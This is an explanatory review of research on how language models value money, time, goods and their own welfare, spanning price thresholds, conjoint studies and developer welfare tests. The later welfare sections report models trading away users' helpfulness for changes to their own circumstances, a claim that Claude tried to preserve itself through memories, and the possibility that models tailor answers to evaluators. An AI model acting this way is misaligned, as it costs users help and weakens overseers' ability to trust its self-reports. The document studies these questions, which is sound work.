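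Changing the language had the largest effects. Llama accepted €0.96 in English but had no threshold below €1,000 in Chinese, and neither did Mixtral in Chinese or Dutch. Gemini accepted or refused one offer depending on a single space in the prompt, even at temperature zero.

Llama looks like the exception among the English prompts, because its price stayed at €0.96 whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. This constant price may come from how the prompt writes each sum, as a number of euros and a number of cents, rather than from a firm view of what an hour is worth. The €0.96 price falls between the largest sum on the grid below one euro and the next sum up, so Llama may just be switching from no to yes once the number of euros is no longer zero.

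Some newer models' prices still vary with the wording. In He and colleagues' experiment across countries, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 gave fairly similar prices under all three wordings, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral-Large-3 did not. All five models set the highest average price for users in Europe. GLM-5.2 averaged $6.30 for users in Europe and $1.10 for users in Africa.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, differences in mean income between countries account for over 80% of the variation in price. Economists often value an hour by the earnings a person gives up, and these models may have learned that rule in training. Applying it here is questionable, because a lower price means that the assistant accepts worse offers on the user's behalf, and a country's name is a poor guide to what a particular user earns. He and colleagues take no position on what would be fair.

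### Waiting for a larger sum

Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of threshold to measure how models value delayed payments. The model chooses between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, a logistic curve gives the future sum that the model treats as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,500 at 12 months, the discount factor is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67, so a dollar in a year counts for 67 cents today.

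The researchers then compared two formulas for how the discount factor $D$ falls with the delay $n$ in months. Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion every month, and hyperbolic discounting falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$D_{\text{exp}}(n) = \delta^n, \qquad D_{\text{hyp}}(n) = \frac{1}{1 + kn}.$$

Suppose the exponential and hyperbolic formulas both give a discount factor of 0.67 at 12 months. At 60 months, the exponential formula gives 0.13, so the model would treat about $7,600 then as equivalent to $1,000 now. The hyperbolic formula gives 0.29, so the equivalent amount would be $3,500.

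GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic formula fitted more capable models better, though this trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent discount curve, because Mazeika and colleagues left out the rest. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't establish that. For example, on a perfectly hyperbolic curve with $k = 1$, a dollar in five years counts for less than two cents.

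A hyperbolic discounter can also reverse its preference as the payment dates approach. In the example above, $k$ is 1/24, and the chooser prefers $1,300 in 36 months to $1,000 in 24 months. Two years later, it would rather have $1,000 at once than $1,300 in a year. People tend to discount hyperbolically too, so a model could have learned the pattern from their writing.

Small models often fail to produce a usable curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several open models choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The fitted answers of Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) imply that it needs less extra money for a longer delay. Like the falling curve in the table of invented answers, this makes no sense as a price for waiting. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

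### Why do people want more to sell than they would pay?

The questions so far ask what sum someone would accept. One can also ask what they would pay for the same good. People's willingness to accept (WTA) is usually higher than their willingness to pay (WTP), and economists have two standard reasons to expect this. The income effect arises because nobody can pay more than they have. A person with €500 can offer at most €500 to keep the view from their window, but they can refuse €5,000 to give it up. The substitution effect depends on how easily money can replace the good. Someone who sells a mug can buy another, so the two prices should be close. The gap can be very large for a good that money can't replace, such as the only clean river in the region.

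Neither effect predicts much of a gap for a mug, but an experiment published in 1990 by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a large one. Half of a group of students received a coffee mug that the campus shop sold for $6, and the students could then trade for real money. The median owner wanted $5.25 to part with a mug, while the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Since the mugs were assigned at random, about half of them should have changed hands, but far fewer did. This tendency to ask for more to give up a thing than one would have paid to get it is called the endowment effect. A common explanation is loss aversion, which means that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and owners experience the sale as a loss.

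These explanations don't carry over easily to a language model, which has no budget to limit what it offers and doesn't own the mug that the prompt says it has. A model that simply judged what the mug is worth should give the same buying and selling price. If it reproduced the human gap, the cause would more likely be imitation of human writing than attachment to the mug. A gap could still be correct when the model acts for a user, who does have a budget and may be unable to replace what they give up.

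### Asking a model for both prices

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test in which a model states both its WTA and its WTP for the same asset on an 11-point percentage scale. Tak and colleagues asked for dollar amounts for mugs, notebooks, umbrellas and other small goods. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for the minimum price at which it would sell. In the other, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay.

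Unlike people, all the models tested would pay more to buy an item than they would accept to sell it. Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89. If it acted on these prices, somebody could repeatedly sell it a typical item for $7 and buy it back for $6, and the model would lose $1 each time. The human gap instead leads to too few trades.

Tak and colleagues suspected that selling suggests wanting to get rid of something. A version that said so outright lowered the selling price from $5.17 to $3.84. Another version removed the suggestion by having somebody ask to buy an unexpected gift, but the price still fell to $4.13, so the gap with the buying price did not close. They also proposed that training for helpfulness makes models set a fair price instead of the highest one they could get. This might explain modest selling prices, but not why the buying price is so much higher.

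The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation, which Tak and colleagues did not test. A model might start from a usual shop price, then lower it if the question contains "minimum" and raise it if the question contains "maximum". Separate yes-or-no offers would avoid this, because they would use neither word.

There is also some evidence that models lack the loss aversion behind the human gap. Tak and colleagues offered coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14. Qwen3-4B accepted roughly when the gain was larger than the loss, whereas a loss-averse chooser would require a clearly larger gain. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models reported how they would feel about winning or losing money. Unlike people in the same experiment, they reported more intense feelings about gains than about equal losses. The paper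 suggests that the cause might be training for agreeable language or the large share of positive words in human writing. It also found that the reported feelings did not fully match the models' choices, so they are only indirect evidence about prices.

### Predicting what people would accept

A model can also predict how much compensation people would demand. Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen (2024) registered a Stanford study of such predictions, *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods*. The models receive a person's characteristics and earlier valuations, and predict how much that person would want for giving up a service such as Facebook. The researchers planned to compare the predictions with an existing survey and a new one, with around 10,000 observations in total.

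The registry lists no results, but *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, probably reports them, since it also tests predictions of willingness to accept for digital and traditional goods. It found that models predict significantly better when given more information about a person than their demographics. Further training on survey data and adding relevant data to the prompt also helped, while changing the temperature or the prompting strategy made little difference. Accuracy varied across goods and groups of people.

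In choice experiments with people, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found that how often someone uses generative AI best predicts how much they would want for giving it up. A model given only a person's age and gender lacks this information, so it is unsurprising that demographics are not enough.

*LLM Time Machines* applies the idea to the past, using models to estimate how much people valued digital goods in the years after their introduction. People today cannot estimate this reliably because their current opinions influence their answers. The paper uses yes-or-no questions in a format that gives human respondents a reason to answer truthfully. A model has nothing at stake, so its answers need checking against surveys from the time, but for many of those years nobody ran one.

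## How is willingness to pay inferred, and does it match people's?

A cash offer puts a price on one thing at a time, but most purchases are bundles. A guest who books a hotel room takes the view, floor, cancellation terms and price together, so a single booking does not reveal which of them mattered. Discrete-choice analysis separates their effects by comparing many choices between bundles that differ in several ways at once. Market researchers usually call a survey made up of such choices a conjoint study, and its respondents do not have to name a price.

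### From choices to a price

The analyst assumes that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, including its price:

$$V = \beta_{\text{view}} \cdot \text{view} + \beta_{\text{club}} \cdot \text{club} + \dots + \beta_{\text{price}} \cdot \text{price}$$

Here "view" is 1 if the room has the view and 0 if it doesn't. A multinomial logit model turns the utilities into the probability of choosing each option. With two options, this probability is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. A program then searches for the weights that best match the recorded choices. Desirable attributes should get positive weights, and the price a negative one.

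Suppose the weights are 0.5 for a view and −0.02 per euro. Rooms A and B are identical, except that A has the view and costs $w$ euros more. The difference in utility is $0.5 - 0.02w$, which is zero at $w = 25$. At that surcharge the chooser picks each room half the time, so its willingness to pay (WTP) for the view is €25. At €10 it would pick A in 57% of choices, and at €100 in 18%. For any attribute $k$,

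$$\text{WTP}_k = \frac{\beta_k}{-\beta_{\text{price}}}.$$

Erratic choices shrink the weights toward zero, but the ratio between them stays the same as long as they all shrink by the same proportion.

Dividing by the price weight causes problems when that weight is small. With a weight of −0.002 instead of −0.02, the view is worth €250, and with −0.0002 it is worth €2,500, although the chooser likes the view no more and is only less sensitive to price. The estimate also becomes much less reliable. An error of 0.001 in the price weight changes the €25 estimate by little more than a euro, but it can move the €250 estimate to anywhere between €167 and €500. If the weight turns positive, the chooser seems to like paying more, and the formula gives a negative price for a view the chooser wants.

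### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

Reusens and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each acting as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. The hotel rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone and cancellation terms, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420). These attributes combine into 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. They took the attributes from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan, which estimates people's willingness to pay for each.

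The models ran at temperature zero, so asking the same question again would normally produce the same answer. The variation that a logit model needs came from the differences between the 240 pairs. Reusens and colleagues put every pair to the models in both orders and fitted the weights separately for each order. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the prices they report have the correct sign.) The table shows the average of the two resulting prices, in Hong Kong dollars:

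| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models would pay less than half as much as the guests for the view, but more than three times as much for free cancellation. They also value the club more than the guests do, partly because the prompt describes it at greater length than the other attributes. Adjusting the guests' prices for inflation raises them by about 18%, which doesn't change these findings.

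Reusens and colleagues conclude that models tend to overestimate human WTP overall. Adding up the prices for everything that separates the best room from the plainest supports this for two of the three models. The total is about HK$2,070 for the guests, HK$1,950 for Gemini, HK$3,130 for GPT-4o and HK$5,460 for Llama. Gemini's total is close to the guests' only because its price for the view is lower than theirs and its prices for the club and free cancellation are higher, so the errors cancel out.

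Llama's inferred willingness to pay for the club is also an extrapolation, because it exceeds HK$1,600 and no two rooms in the experiment differed in price by more than that.

The researchers also tested four smaller models but left them out of the results. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first room, regardless of what the rooms offered. For the smaller models, the weights often explained the choices poorly, and some fits implied a preference for higher prices. The comparison with hotel guests therefore covers only models for which the method gave usable estimates of willingness to pay.

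### Students, business travellers and earlier bookings

A real assistant usually knows something about its user. Reusens and colleagues added one of two user descriptions to the prompt: a student who wants to travel as cheaply as possible, or a business traveler whose company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible.

For the student, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. This leaves no trade-off to estimate, because any large enough weight on price predicts all the choices equally well. The other two models chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs, and the fit gave them negative prices for the view and for higher floors. Those prices mean little because they depend on so few exceptions.

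For the business traveller, inferred willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 in Llama, HK$12,730 in GPT-4o and HK$92,562 in Gemini. Gemini's figure is nearly 30 times the price of the most expensive room in the experiment. Its willingness to pay for the six attributes rose by factors of 26 to 131, which suggests that the weight it gave to price had come close to zero.

The gap was far smaller among people in the 2015 study, where business travellers would pay HK$513 for club access and leisure travellers HK$411. But those business travellers had not all been told that cost didn't matter. If the company pays for everything, a model acting for the user can reasonably ignore the price, and WTP is then the wrong measure of the result. Gemini's HK$92,562 shows that it nearly ignored the price, not that it would pay that much for club access.

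Information about earlier bookings had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the price of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Adding the business description made Gemini's price weight positive, and the researchers reported no prices for it. The model seemed to treat a higher price as a sign of greater comfort.

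Three examples of cheaper choices lowered the prices overall and brought them closer to the human ones, although the price of the view rose. A single example worked less reliably. When its two rooms differed as much as possible, it lowered all of Llama's and Gemini's prices but raised GPT-4o's for everything except the minibar. Combining the student description with the three examples gave Llama fairly realistic prices, such as HK$181 for the club and HK$164 for free cancellation.

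This is weaker evidence than it may appear that the model has learned what this user values. Most of the original prices were too high, so anything that lowers them will bring many of them closer to the benchmark. A better test would compare the model's later choices with those of the person who made the earlier bookings.

### Toothpaste and laptops

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) studies whether models could replace some of firms' customer surveys, and its conclusions have become more cautious over successive revisions. The October 2025 abstract described willingness-to-pay estimates from models as realistic and comparable to human estimates. The April 2026 abstract says they are sometimes comparable, but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed".

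In a pilot study in the October version of Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), an early OpenAI model played a randomly selected customer choosing between tubes of toothpaste. Its choices gave weights of 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 per dollar of price, and the ratio of the two makes fluoride worth $3.40. An earlier survey of people had found $3.27, and the model's training data could not have included that survey.

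The match was no longer close in the main studies, where the researchers switched to GPT-3.5 Turbo, varied the flavour as well, and used every combination of brand and other attributes. The model's willingness to pay for fluoride rose to $8.20 in one study and $9.30 in another, compared with $2.60 and $2.90 in two new samples of about 300 people. Brand and colleagues think the changes to the questions probably affected the model's choices but not the people's.

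For laptops, the willingness to pay inferred from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers was 64 to 90% of people's for storage and memory. But its answers favored a Microsoft Surface over a MacBook, while people preferred the MacBook. Its answers also matched people's poorly on new features. They implied a willingness to pay extra for cucumber or pancake toothpaste, which people disliked, and about $1,074 for a laptop's built-in projector, more than three times what people would pay. GPT-4o's answers implied about $333 for the projector, close to the human figure. Both models are now old, but a market researcher could not have known which of the two figures to trust without asking people.

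Further training on human answers helped in some cases. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on one toothpaste survey, its answers correctly showed a dislike of both new flavours, which the survey had not included. Training it on laptop answers also corrected its price for the projector, but moved most of its prices for tablets further from the human ones. The revised abstract therefore recommends models as a supplement to human studies, mainly for firms that already have survey data on the same product category and population. *Large Language Models for Market Research* takes a similar position and proposes a statistical method for combining human and model answers.

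The models did worst at estimating differences between groups of customers. People earning less than $50,000 would pay $17.80 for an extra gigabyte of memory, and people earning more than $150,000 would pay $19.40. When Brand and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same incomes, the inferred prices were −$4.40 and $99.60. The $99.60 isn't usable either, because the price weight for the high-income customers was positive. The model seems to have exaggerated the effect of income, much as Gemini exaggerated the difference between a student and a business traveller.

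Further training produced the opposite error. In the human sample, men would pay $50 to avoid a MacBook and women would pay $249 to get one. The retrained model's willingness to pay was $45 for men and $57 for women. In such a case, an average over all customers could look accurate but mislead a firm about both groups.

### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on trade-offs that come up less often in shopping. They wrote 28 short biographies of invented people, covering work, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied the household income, age at death and year of birth in each story. Some versions also mentioned hardship at work or good health. Respondents read two stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves.

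The analysis uses 29,748 of these choices, made by 2,907 Americans in the spring of 2025 and weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4, told to answer as an American adult, answered each of the same pairs once with a single letter and once after reasoning.

#### Predicting a person's choice

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often than another person did, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The model's percentages are calculated from the reported correlations of 0.33 and 0.36.

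A predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even with no insight into any individual. Suppose 71% of people choose the first of two lives. Two random people then agree with probability $0.71^2 + 0.29^2$, or 59%. A predictor that always names the more popular life agrees with a random person 71% of the time. Its rate is higher because it never gives the minority's answer.

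People's answers are also noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. From these figures, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random in 30% of cases, and that on average 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life. By these estimates, a model as consistent as GPT-5.4 would agree with people only about 69% of the time even if it always identified the majority's preference. GPT-5.4 is close to that limit. The researchers estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference for 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

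A person's own earlier choice remains a better guide than the model, at 74% against 68%.

#### Trade-offs that agree and trade-offs that don't

To infer how much income people would give up for, say, a longer life, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated a weight for each attribute and divided it by the weight on income. Income enters as a logarithm, so the result is a percentage change in income rather than a fixed sum.

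They first compared the value of the 28 stories, leaving aside the details they had varied. Stories that people valued more also tended to be worth more to GPT-5.4. When the model answered directly, the slope of the line relating the two sets of valuations was 1.00, and people's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's. When it reasoned first, the slope was 1.28 and people's valuations accounted for 58% of the variation.

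The model and people agree less closely on individual attributes. Relative to income, GPT-5.4's direct answers valued a longer life roughly 45% more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work roughly a third less. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide, and the one for longevity runs from no difference to about 90% more. When the model reasoned before answering, it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did, a statistically significant difference, and avoiding hardship 75% more. The human answers on good health and year of birth were too noisy to be a useful benchmark.

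Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of individual choices but worsened its trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, while weighing income against years of life depends more on intuition. A model can therefore be good at predicting which option people choose and still give the wrong price. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues' utilities could score well on accuracy and still imply the wrong trade-offs.

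### What agreement with people supports

The life-story results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict what a typical American would choose, but they don't show that it holds the same values. Abdel Haq and colleagues told the model to answer as an American adult, which asks it to predict other people's values, and they make no claim about its own.

Disagreement with people is no better evidence of a model's values than agreement. Llama's price of HK$1,273 for a hotel smartphone could equally reflect a strange preference or a bad guess about what guests want.

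GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have matched the human averages for trade-offs between income and longevity by memorising them, because the survey results were not yet public when the researchers questioned it. Its training data probably included earlier research on how people value longer lives, though, and it could have applied that research to the new stories. That would still count as successful prediction, but the model might do worse on a subject that nobody has studied. In the hotel study, the human prices had been public for a decade, and the models' prices were still far from most of them.

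Models may also have learned shop prices instead of what people are willing to pay. Brand and colleagues studied features partly for this reason, since a web page normally lists a laptop's price but not what its memory is worth to a customer. A hotel's surcharge for club access is easier to find, so estimates of willingness to pay for features like that need more caution.

The lack of variation in a model's answers is a more serious limitation. It helps GPT-5.4 predict better than a second person does, but it also hides differences between people that a seller or a government may need to know about. Suppose half of a hotel's guests would pay €50 for a view and the other half nothing. The average is €25, the same as if every guest would pay €25. At a surcharge of €40, the hotel would sell the view to half of its guests in the first case and to none in the second.

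Abdel Haq and colleagues found that giving the model more information about each person, which might have restored some of this variation, did not meaningfully improve the match with people's choices. This was true when they added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and when they also added answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* found that richer personal information did improve predictions, but it was predicting how much people want for giving up particular goods. How someone already uses a good may be a fairly direct clue to the price they would want for it, whereas a general wish to live long is little help in predicting whether they would rather have been a pastor or a folk singer.

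## What will a model give up on its own behalf?

In the life-story study, GPT-5.4 answered as an American adult. Other researchers describe the stakes as the model's own and ask it to give something up on its own behalf. Mazeika and colleagues did not do this when they compared GPT-4o's wellbeing with people's.

### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) used a simple game in which the model's stated goal is to score as many points as possible. In one version, the prompt says that the highest-scoring option also brings a pain penalty. In another, it says that a lower-scoring option brings a pleasure reward. The researchers varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure and looked for the level at which the highest-scoring option was no longer the majority choice.

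This switching point is an indifference point measured in pain instead of money. In an invented example, a model chooses between 3 points with pain and 1 point without it, 20 times at each pain level. It picks the 3 points 19 times when the pain is 2 out of 10, 12 times when it is 5, and 4 times when it is 8. Its indifference point is therefore between 5 and 8, where avoiding the pain is worth two points to the model.

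Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each had a switching point in at least one trade-off. This criterion is lenient, since a model could meet it on pain and ignore pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B showed some graded sensitivity to both. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but tended to choose points over pleasure at every intensity, so the game can't be used to measure how many points either is worth to them. Cedro and colleagues had the same problem with Mixtral, which refused every electric shock.

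The points are never redeemed, and the program runs the same way whether the prompt sets the pain at 2 or 8. Keeling and colleagues ask whether models can recreate the motivational force of pain and pleasure, which they think may bear on debates about sentience. If a model gives up points to avoid severe pain, this shows that a description of severe pain can outweigh an instruction to score points. A model that feels nothing could make the same choice, because people avoid severe pain in most of the text it learned from. A useful control would replace "pain" with an invented word on the same scale. If the model still gave up points, it would be reacting to any penalty with a large number.

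### Paying for a preferred option

The game also doesn't compare the model's choices with preferences it stated beforehand. Tagliabue and Dung made that comparison in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, using a virtual environment where models could move around and choose between alternatives, some of which carried costs.

A model's choice shows little about how strongly it prefers an option unless it has to give something up to get it. Suppose a model says it prefers philosophy to routine coding, and picks philosophy in 9 runs out of 10 when neither task uses any of its budget. If it still picks philosophy in 8 runs out of 10 when doing so uses up half its budget, the preference is strong relative to the budget. If it does so in only 1 run, the preference is weak and matters mainly when the options are otherwise equal.

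Tagliabue and Dung generally found robust correlations between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. This is evidence that what a model says about its preferences is connected to what it does. It is weaker evidence that the preferences would matter outside the experiment, because a model playing a character who likes philosophy would also choose philosophy, and the budget exists only within the experiment. In a second experiment, the models' answers generally changed when the prompt changed, but they stayed consistent in some specific ways, so the variation was not simply random.

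### How Anthropic ranks tasks

Developers now run such tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a model welfare assessment. (A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic leaves open whether its models have experiences, but measures their preferences in case they matter morally.

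Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes how the company scores preferences between tasks. The model compares tasks two at a time, and Anthropic fits an Elo score to each of 3,600 tasks, as chess federations do for players. On the usual chess scale, a task with score $R_x$ beats one with score $R_y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_x - R_y)/400}},$$

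so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Unlike the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, this formula has no separate spread for each task. The comparisons run over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, a format that pairs competitors with similar results so far. If every task meets one opponent per round, that makes 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of the possible pairs.

A ranking alone doesn't explain why a task is popular, because any two tasks differ in many ways. Anthropic therefore rewrote each of 50 tasks to vary one property, such as harm or difficulty, while keeping the rest constant. It compared the versions with a fixed set of reference tasks and calculated how much the win rate changed for each one-point change in the property.

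Opus 4.8 strongly avoids harmful tasks, as Anthropic directly trains it to. It ranks a request from siblings who want to make their father's widow miserable enough to sell her house near the bottom, and one from a developer whose log parser lets malformed lines through only on some days near the top. On average, it also avoids difficult tasks more than its predecessors did, but it chooses tasks more often as difficulty first increases, then less often as they get harder still.

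These preferences can change quickly between versions. Opus 4.8 had the weakest preference of any model tested for tasks that involve invention or let the model define the result. Claude Opus 5 came out two months later. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the new model strongly prefers both kinds of task. One of its favourite tasks was to write a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself.

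### Welfare against helpfulness and harm

In a separate test, Anthropic has the model choose between a change to its own circumstances and an improvement in how helpful or harmless it is. The welfare changes include having a say in its training and being consulted before feature steering, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity to alter its behaviour. The improvements come from a set of 50, divided into five levels from smallest to largest. At the lowest, the model could spare one user "a brief flicker of annoyance they'd forget within the hour". At the highest, it would reliably refuse requests that would otherwise have enabled a cyberattack harming thousands of people.

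Each trade comes in an instance version, which affects only the current conversation, and a policy version, which affects all copies of the model and all users. The system card gives these rates for Opus 4.8:

| Improvement given up | Scope | Chose the welfare change |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm on the level of a ruined day | Instance | under 10% |
| Preventing serious financial harm | Policy | 17% |
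| Largest gain in helpfulness | Instance | 24% |
| Largest gain in helpfulness | Policy | 68% |

The five levels work like the rows of a price list. For policy-level helpfulness, the model still takes the welfare change more than half the time at the top level, so its average indifference point lies beyond anything Anthropic offered. But the levels have no common unit, and no formula converts them into a price. The loss would fall mostly on users, who would get a less helpful or less safe assistant, so the rates show how much of other people's benefit the model would trade for changes to its own situation.

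Opus 4.8 was more willing to trade away helpfulness than any earlier model, and this willingness has kept growing. In June, Anthropic listed a greater readiness to make such trades among Claude Sonnet 5's new behaviours. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, writes that this model is consistently the most willing so far but still accepts almost no specific harm. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he writes that he found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Anthropic's November models.

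Anthropic says it cannot tell whether the increase comes from emerging self-interest or from more attention to wellbeing in training. Mowshowitz explains much of it more simply. He thinks these tests have mostly measured whether a model notices scale. In his view, if mildly inconveniencing one user brings something good to every copy of Claude and to many future users, accepting is the right answer. He acknowledges that the Opus 5 test made some attempt to match the scope of the two sides. But Anthropic had already done this for Opus 4.8, and policy-level trades were still more popular. The model's stated reasons were that a say in future training is only symbolic if it applies to one conversation, and that a little more helpfulness adds little to what all users already get.

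#### For itself or for another copy

Anthropic also checked whether the model favours itself by repeating the instance-level choices with the welfare change going to a different copy of Opus 4.8. The model chose the change at an average rate of 0.46 for the other copy and 0.44 for itself, which is hard to reconcile with narrow selfishness.

The averages hide large differences between the changes on offer. Opus 4.8 chose the ability to end a conversation 36 percentage points more often for the other copy than for itself. It chose to find out whether its advice had helped 18 points more often when the information would come to itself. The first result could mean that the model plays down its own need for protection. It could also reflect the copies' different situations, since the copy answering the question has no reason to leave its calm conversation, while the other might be talking to somebody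 abusive.

When recent models choose a welfare change, about half of their responses justify it as better for the user. When Anthropic removed these responses, Opus 4.8's rate of choosing welfare changes fell by only 4%. That makes it less likely that concern for users drives the result, although a model can have a reason without writing it down.

### Who is asking

Opus 4.8 chooses the welfare change more often when told that the question comes from Anthropic's model welfare team, and more often still when also told that Anthropic believes training leads models to undermine their own values. The percentages above come from a prompt that names Anthropic. Anthropic says that comparisons between models and between interventions are more informative than the absolute rates, and that earlier models' answers depended on the framing in the same way.

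The ranking of the interventions also depends on the framing. When the prompt named Anthropic, the two interventions that Opus 4.8 chose most readily over helpfulness would give it a say in training and in the deployment of its successors. When the prompt did not name Anthropic, they fell to ninth and twelfth. The model's stated reason was that its input might then carry no weight. This is a sensible response to a less credible offer, so the drop is not clear evidence that the model was trying to please the welfare team. The ability to end conversations, continued deployment and better memory ranked low with both prompts.

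Some models warn that their own self-reports may be unreliable. Mowshowitz describes Claude Mythos Preview, whose assessment Anthropic published in April 2026, as the first model to tell the welfare team that such assessments could not be trusted. Opus 5 said in 74% of cases that it might be answering positively only because of its training, compared with 99% for Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz takes these warnings as strong evidence that something distorts the self-reports. But the warnings are self-reports too, and training could have produced them as easily as the reports of contentment. Opus 4.8's answers changed when Anthropic altered the prompt, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's insight into itself.

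### What could produce these choices?

One possibility is that the model has a stable disposition, meaning that it would make similar trades wherever they came up, including in ordinary work where nobody mentions welfare. Training may have created this disposition, but it could still affect what the model does, just as a trained aversion to harm affects which requests it refuses. The interventions that ranked low under both prompts are consistent with this explanation. The evidence for it would be much stronger if a model gave up something, such as a better result on a task it was working on, to obtain the changes it ranks highly, and weaker if the ranking disappeared once the choice had consequences. Anthropic says it has not tested whether the model consistently defends its preferences and acts on them across contexts.

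A model could also have learned to describe itself in a way that doesn't affect anything else it does. Stable rankings cannot rule this out, because a well-learned script is stable too. Mowshowitz claims in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Opus 4.7 answers welfare questions as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them. A mismatch between what a model says and what it does would support that claim, and Mowshowitz thinks he has found one. Opus 5 gives memory a very low priority, yet he reports that Claude has tried to preserve itself by writing memories to itself. He doesn't say how often this happened, and a model may save notes simply to finish its work. A more direct test would compare versions of a model from before and after it is trained on material about its own nature. If its welfare answers changed but its behaviour in other tasks did not, that would suggest a script. If both changed,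 the training would have affected more than the model's self-description.

The model may instead be inferring what the questioner wants to hear. That would explain the higher rates for the welfare team, but the model may also believe that the team can deliver what it offers. To test which explanation is right, Anthropic could send prompts from two of its teams, such as the welfare team and a team looking for excessive self-interest. Both would have the same power to make the change, and the prompts would differ only in what the team seems to hope for. A sharp drop in the rates under the second prompt would suggest that the model is fitting its answers to the questioner, while similar rates would count against that explanation.

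Questions about self-preservation are especially prone to this problem, since a model might expect Anthropic to be alarmed if it showed an interest in its own survival. Anthropic raised this concern and, partly because of it, tried the prompt without the company's name. Continued deployment still ranked low, but a model that suspects a safety test could give the same cautious answer whether or not the prompt names the tester.

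Anthropic is also measuring its own product. It trains the model, writes the questions and chooses the prompt for the main results, and it has a commercial interest in a model that seems content and safe. In this case, however, the prompt it chose made Opus 4.8 put its own welfare first more often, and the company published results it could not explain. Outside researchers can give the released models similar choices, but they need Anthropic's cooperation to compare versions from different stages of training.

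## How far do answers move with order, wording and task?

A model can reasonably answer differently when a prompt names Anthropic's welfare team, because the name gives it information about the offer. Swapping options A and B or adding a blank line gives it no such information, so if a valuation moves with these changes, part of it comes from how the question was laid out.

### A model that always answers "A"

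Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label, regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues use counterbalancing, which means asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. A model that always answers A then has an even split between the two outcomes, which is counted as indifference. Critics objected that such a model may not have compared the outcomes at all, in which case averaging makes noise look like indifference.

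Mazeika and colleagues reply in an appendix that some models express indifference by always picking the same letter when a tie isn't allowed. For example, GPT-4o answers A in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. In both orders, it picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Its choice depends on the order only at amounts in between, where the two options are presumably close in value. They also find that utilities fitted to the average over both orders predict new choices better.

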